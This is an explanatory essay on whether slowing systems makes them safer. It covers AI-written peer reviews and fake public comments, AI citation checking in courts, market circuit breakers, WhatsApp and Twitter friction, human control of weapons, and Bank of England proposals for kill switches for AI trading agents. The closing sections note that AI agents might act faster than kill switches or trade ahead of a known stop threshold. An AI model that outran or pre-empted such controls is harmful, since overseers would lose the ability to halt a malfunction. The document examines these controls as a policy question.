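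arXiv, a website where scientists share papers that usually haven't been through peer review, announced a stricter practice for computer science in *Attention Authors* (2025). Since 31 October 2025, review articles and opinion papers in that field have had to be accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv said AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write", but arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. The change reduces the work of arXiv's moderators but sends the same papers to reviewers at journals and conferences.

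Peer reviewers use AI too. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had substantially written or altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They based this on how often certain words appeared across all the reviews, without trying to identify individual authors. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, which fits the idea that reviewers rely on AI more when time is short.

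### Comments from nobody

Public consultations had a similar problem before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one student submitted using simple software. The commission still voted on the plan that year, but the number of comments was useless as a measure of public opinion.

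Language models make fake comments harder to spot because each one can be worded differently. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance. Weiss revealed what he had done, so their origin is certain, but his demonstration doesn't show how common such comments are.

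### Checking with AI

Institutions can also use AI to check submissions. Under the queue formula, even a modest gain in checking speed greatly helps an overloaded office. If AI shortened each check by a tenth, the office could handle about 111 cases a day, and the time each case takes at 95 arrivals a day would fall by more than two thirds.

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) tests how well AI can check legal citations, using 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real briefs written before 2022, with errors planted in them. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search legal databases and the web, found 82.8 per cent of the errors.

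| Planted error | Share found |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the argument | 84.0% |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The agent did badly on page numbers mainly because free databases often omit the official ones. It also found more than ten citation errors that the original lawyers had missed. But these percentages don't measure false alarms, so a tool that flagged every citation would score 100%. The trial also didn't take place in a working court, so it doesn't show how much time judges would save.

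An AI checker may also accept a misreading that a similar model produced, because models can share errors, as in the market experiments. Tests that use planted errors don't fully measure this risk. Specialised legal research tools aren't a complete safeguard either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or false material in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers.

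A human check can catch what the software misses if the person looks independently. Suppose a tool misses 17 per cent of errors and a clerk misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 3 per cent of errors get past both. If the clerk accepts the tool's report without checking, as a busy clerk has good reason to do, 17 per cent get through.

Judges have started using AI themselves. The journalist Akul Saxena reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) that more than 60 per cent of federal judges have used it at least once. In March 2026, Los Angeles Superior Court began testing software that drafts tentative rulings in civil cases, according to *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI* (2026), a press release from the law firm Kolmogorov Law. Such rulings appear the day before a hearing and become final unless a party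 asks to argue the case, which leaves little time to notice a mistake the judge has missed.

AI mistakes have already reached legal decisions. Charlotin lists a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that did not exist. The next month, Georgia's Supreme Court cancelled a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had used invented material. Courts corrected both errors, but doing so added to the work that AI was supposed to reduce.

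### Rules that arrive late

Rule-makers face a slower version of the same problem, because technology can change while they deliberate. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, before the law had passed. Legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, and its obligations began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

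Technology had made the draft outdated before any of it applied, but the legislators noticed and rewrote it. Because of the delay, developers still had nearly three years after ChatGPT's release before those obligations took effect.

US courts have responded unevenly to AI. Court systems or bar associations in 38 states have issued rules or guidance on it, according to R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. The Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's court system discourages such requirements. In 2026, three years after the first prominent US case of invented citations, Florida changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

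The Florida rule may last longer because it concerns the accuracy of the filing rather than the tool used to write it. Disclosing AI use helps a clerk decide what to check first when few filings use AI. If most do, as Stanford's estimate suggests for self-represented complaints in Santa Clara, it doesn't narrow down what to check by much.

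## Intervention evidence: what happens when systems are slowed on purpose

Florida's rule slows lawyers and litigants slightly, because they have to look up a case before citing it. If speed makes a system fragile, slowing it on purpose should make it more stable. This is a more direct test than studying failures, but authorities tend to slow systems during or just after a crisis, when much else is changing too. In addition, most of the measures tested so far slowed people and fixed algorithms, not language-model agents.

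### How the US price limits work

A month after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual shares. These pauses began only after a price had already moved sharply. On 31 May 2012 it approved a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down, which stops extreme trades from happening at all, as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains. This is the rule that Wang and Saxena copied for their simulated market. For a large company whose shares cost about $40, it works like this:

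1. A computer averages the price of trades over the last five minutes, which gives $40.
2. It sets limits 5 per cent below and above the average, at $38 and $42. Most smaller companies have limits of 10 per cent.
3. Exchanges refuse any trade outside the limits, so nobody can sell at $37.
4. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or if the sellers withdraw.
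5. Otherwise, trading in the share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes. It restarts with an auction, and the computer sets new limits around the new price.

The rule works automatically. It would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture, but it slows a fall rather than forbidding it. A share that drops 5 per cent before each of five pauses, and reopens at the same price each time, goes from $40 to about $31 in a little over 25 minutes, which gives investors who think $31 is too cheap that long to notice.

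### The morning of 1,278 halts

The rule was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy set off a worldwide sell-off. Before US stock exchanges opened at 9:30, the most actively traded S&P 500 fund had fallen more than 5 per cent below its last closing price. S&P 500 futures had reached their 5 per cent limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day and 327 affected exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares.

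One safeguard had helped to trigger another. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, precautions against a catastrophic sell-off delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the shares that these funds owned. Without current prices for those shares, traders could not tell what the funds were worth. If 45 per cent of a fund's holdings have no current price, and a trader's guesses about them could be 10 per cent too high, the whole fund could be worth 4.5 per cent less than she thinks. She will only buy at a discount of about that size, which is nearly enough to reach a 5 per cent limit.

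The late openings don't explain everything, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply, and the New York Stock Exchange doesn't open the shares in that index. The exchanges also made things worse by responding inconsistently, and agreed to harmonise their halts the following year, as Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports. In Perrow's terms, the safeguards had added interactive complexity. But we can't know whether prices would have fallen further without the limits.

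### China's four days

China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market in January 2016. If the main index moved 5 per cent from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended trading for the day. The market fell past both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. Regulators suspended the rule the next day, by which time the market had lost more than 10 per cent.

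A circuit breaker can worsen the fall it is meant to stop, because investors hurry to sell before trading halts. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how it works even when nobody panics. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows another $50 and buys shares worth $150. While the market is open, she can sell as prices fall and repay the loan. During a halt she can't, and if bad news cut the value of her shares by two thirds, she would lose everything. She therefore sells enough to repay the loan before the halt begins. The buyers value the shares less than she does, so the price drops and the index moves closer to the threshold that triggers the halt.

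In the model, volatility rises steeply as the market approaches the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. According to an earlier summary of their work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices. It can still leave investors better off if much of the trading it stops is irrational speculation, but it does harm if they mostly trade to share risks.

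Research on the Chinese case is divided. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price discovery and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that hit their individual price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices, known as the magnet effect, grew six-fold when the index came within 3 per cent of the circuit breaker, though only a few shares were involved. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5 and 7 per cent thresholds.

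All of these studies had only two days of halts to examine, and the market was also falling for other reasons. It rose by about 2 per cent on the first day without the circuit breaker, but ended the month more than a fifth lower than it began. The circuit breaker may have deepened the falls on the two days it was triggered, but it can't have caused the whole decline.

China's thresholds probably mattered. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points closed the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The US thresholds for market-wide halts are 7, 13 and 20 per cent. US shares reached the first on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and never reached the second. Chen nevertheless asked whether trading needed to pause so often when the bad news was real, according to MIT Sloan, his business school. The comparison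 between the countries is rough, because individual investors dominate trading in China.

### Slower exchanges

Halts give people time to think, but some exchanges have also added delays far too short for that, to make speed less profitable. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through about 38 miles of coiled cable. It updates the prices of certain orders already on its book without this delay, so a stale price is gone by the time a fast trader's order arrives. Delaying everything equally would not change who wins a race. The races that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London lasted 79 microseconds on average, so a 350-microsecond delay is more than long enough.

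The effects of a delay depend partly on who is exempt from it. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began to impose a delay of one to three milliseconds on orders that accept an existing price, but it let some traders who post prices skip the wait. Those traders could withdraw an offer when they saw a large order arriving elsewhere. Sean Foley and his co-authors found that this arrangement helped the exempt traders but raised trading costs across the Canadian market.

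Taiwan's stock exchange moved in the opposite direction on 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Until then it had collected orders and matched them every five seconds, much like the batch auctions that Budish and his co-authors recommend. If batch auctions protect traders from losing money when others trade against their outdated prices, those losses should have risen after the switch.

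*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) finds that trading became more expensive overall when Taiwan switched to continuous trading. The paper compares 100 large Taiwanese companies with shares in South Korea, which had responded to the pandemic in similar ways but did not change its trading system. One cost of providing liquidity rose in Taiwan, and the others fell by less. The overall increase came from the most heavily traded shares, while in less traded ones the two effects cancelled out. Prices did not become clearly more accurate, even though continuous trading lets news affect them sooner.

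Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Using Hong Kong for comparison, it attributes lower costs, more liquidity and steadier prices to the switch to continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a trading firm that competes on speed, so it has an interest in the answer. Indriawan and colleagues also urge caution, because the switch coincided with the pandemic's disruption of markets worldwide.

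The Taiwanese evidence mostly concerns the cost of trading rather than fragility, and it involves a much longer interval than the tenth of a second in Budish's proposal. Taiwan also kept some slower procedures. The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) notes that each trading day still opens and closes with an auction. According to an earlier issue of The Taiwan Monthly, the exchange also postpones matching in a share during the day if the next trade would be more than 3.5 per cent away from the average of the last five minutes. An exchange can therefore speed up ordinary trading while keeping a slower procedure for sudden moves.

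### Friction on platforms

Messaging and social media companies have also tried to slow people down. In January 2019 WhatsApp limited users worldwide to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, down from 20. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a long chain of people, and it soon reported that such forwards had fallen by 70 per cent. The company's figure compares two moments early in the pandemic. WhatsApp can't read the messages, so nobody knows how much of the fall was in false messages.

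Whether such a limit stops a rumour or only delays it depends on how contagious the rumour is. If each person who receives it passes it to four others, it reaches a million people in about 10 rounds of forwarding. If a limit halves that number to two, the rumour takes about 20 rounds to spread as far, which gives fact-checkers more time. If the limit cuts the number from 1.5 to 0.75, the rumour dies out after reaching about four people on average. Philipe de Freitas Melo and his co-authors simulated the five-chat limit using data from public WhatsApp groups, and found that it delayed the spread considerably but could not stop highly viral content.

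Twitter tried a different kind of friction before the 2020 US election. When users pressed the retweet button, it invited them to add a comment first, though they could leave the box empty. Twitter reported that total sharing fell by 20 per cent. The company had hoped that people would add their own thoughts, but 45 per cent of the comments were a single word of agreement, so there was little sign that the extra step made people think more. Twitter withdrew the change that December after about eight weeks.

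Other prompts target thinking directly. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled 20 experiments with almost 27,000 people, some of whom were first asked to consider whether a headline was accurate. The prompt reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 10 per cent, so if 30 people in a hundred would have shared a falsehood, about 27 still would. An independent team repeated one of the early experiments and found no effect with 701 people, then a small one after more than doubling the sample.

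Most of these experiments showed people a prompt and immediately asked what they would share. In a field experiment on Twitter, Pennycook and his colleagues sent a message about the accuracy of a single headline to more than 5,000 users who had shared links to highly partisan websites. Over the next 24 hours, these users shared news from slightly higher-quality sources. This is weak evidence of how people would respond after a month of daily prompts, which they might learn to click away. None of this research measured whether elections or public debate became more stable.

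### Human control and crisis lines

Armed forces slow their machines by requiring people to take part. A US Defense Department directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

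On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, so each country would have to trust the other's account of what happens inside its command centres. It also covers only the final decision, not the warnings and briefings that inform it.

The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, following President Trump's summit with Xi. Such a channel is meant to speed up explanations, so that one side can say an attack was a malfunction before the other responds. It doesn't slow weapons down. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. However, a line only helps if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined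 a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Nobody has measured the effect of the directive, the statement or the new channel on the risk of war. Wars between nuclear powers are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. The two governments could at least hold unannounced drills and record how long it takes to reach an official who can order a unit to stand down.

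### What slowing costs

A trading halt stops people with good reasons to trade as well as those who are panicking. A pension fund that has to raise cash by noon can't sell the halted asset, so it may sell something else, which spreads the pressure to another market.

Trading can also move to exchanges that haven't been slowed. NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019 after losing business. Indriawan and colleagues point out that exchanges earn more when people trade more, and that continuous trading increased volume in Taiwan. An exchange may therefore have little reason to slow trading even if investors would benefit. By early 2021 only one US company, Cboe, had permission to hold batch auctions, and it planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges. Limit Up-Limit Down avoids the problem of trading moving to another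 US stock exchange because it applies to all of them at once.

No such common rule binds opponents in a war. An anti-ship missile that appears 30 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 100 seconds. If the ship's captain spends 60 seconds getting a second opinion, the defences have 40 seconds left to stop the missile. A navy that requires second opinions needs better sensors or more layers of defence to make up for the delay. Otherwise it will be tempted to drop the requirement in a crisis, when second opinions matter most.

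### Who may stop the machines

A brake's trigger can be human or automatic. A person can weigh unusual circumstances but may be too slow, as nobody could have ordered the five-second pause of 2010 in time. A person may also hesitate, because the disruption from an unnecessary stop is obvious, but nobody sees a disaster that a stop prevented. An automatic trigger acts without that delay but sometimes fires by mistake. For example, a trigger might catch every real emergency but also fire on one ordinary day in a hundred. If a real emergency comes once in 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the trigger will fire about 11 times in that period, and about 10 of those will be false alarms.

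The best compromise may be to stop systems automatically and restart them deliberately. False alarms are then tolerable if each one causes a delay of only a few minutes. The trigger should also not rely on the model it is meant to stop, or on a similar one, because the trigger and the model could then fail in the same situation. The halt that performed best in Wang and Saxena's simulations was a fixed rule of this kind.

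A price trigger still can't detect every failure. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion of AI and financial contagion among bankers, technology companies and academics. Consortium members distinguished an outage that spreads within minutes from shared errors that build up gradually and may only become visible when someone compares several firms. If 20 banks' models all overvalue the same kind of loan by 3 per cent, there is no price jump to set off the trigger. Members suggested that firms voluntarily report their systems' outputs, and that each firm decide in advance which signals reveal a failure and how to contain it.

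At the February meeting, some members doubted that stopping a system is always safe. The minutes give the example of a kill switch that shuts down a system but also blocks payments across the financial system. Members also discussed how agents might make decisions too fast for existing kill switches and circuit breakers. Some wondered whether these risks differ from those of ordinary algorithmic trading, and others replied that AI is less predictable and can act on a larger scale. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

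### Proposals for a market-wide stop

The Bank of England's position changed during 2026. In March its Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). On 1 April the committee published its view that firms were not yet using such agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system (Bruce 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen, which the Bank denied.

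In her June speech, Breeden went further and asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, Seers (2026) notes. Breeden said those rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. By 30 September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

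Breeden presented the market-wide stop as a subject for research, and much of its design is still undecided. An exchange would need to identify which orders come from agents, or else stop all traders. Stopping only the agents could remove buyers as well as sellers, since some models steadied prices in the simulated markets. A stop that cancels waiting orders has different effects from one that only blocks new ones. If traders expect agents to lose access at a known threshold, their agents may sell before the market reaches it, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

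The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Those simulations could also compare different triggers before anyone installs one. Breeden is also considering backups, such as having one bank take over another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks prepared to do in 2022. Stopping a faulty system would then do less damage.

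A stop that covers only Britain could push trading abroad or fail to reach agents that trade through foreign exchanges. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, and wants more international testing of advanced models. He suggested in an interview with Politico, summarised by Lebanon24, that regulation could come later. Britain plans to promote common standards for AI when it leads the G20 group of large economies, but Trump has rejected global oversight of the American companies that build the most advanced models.
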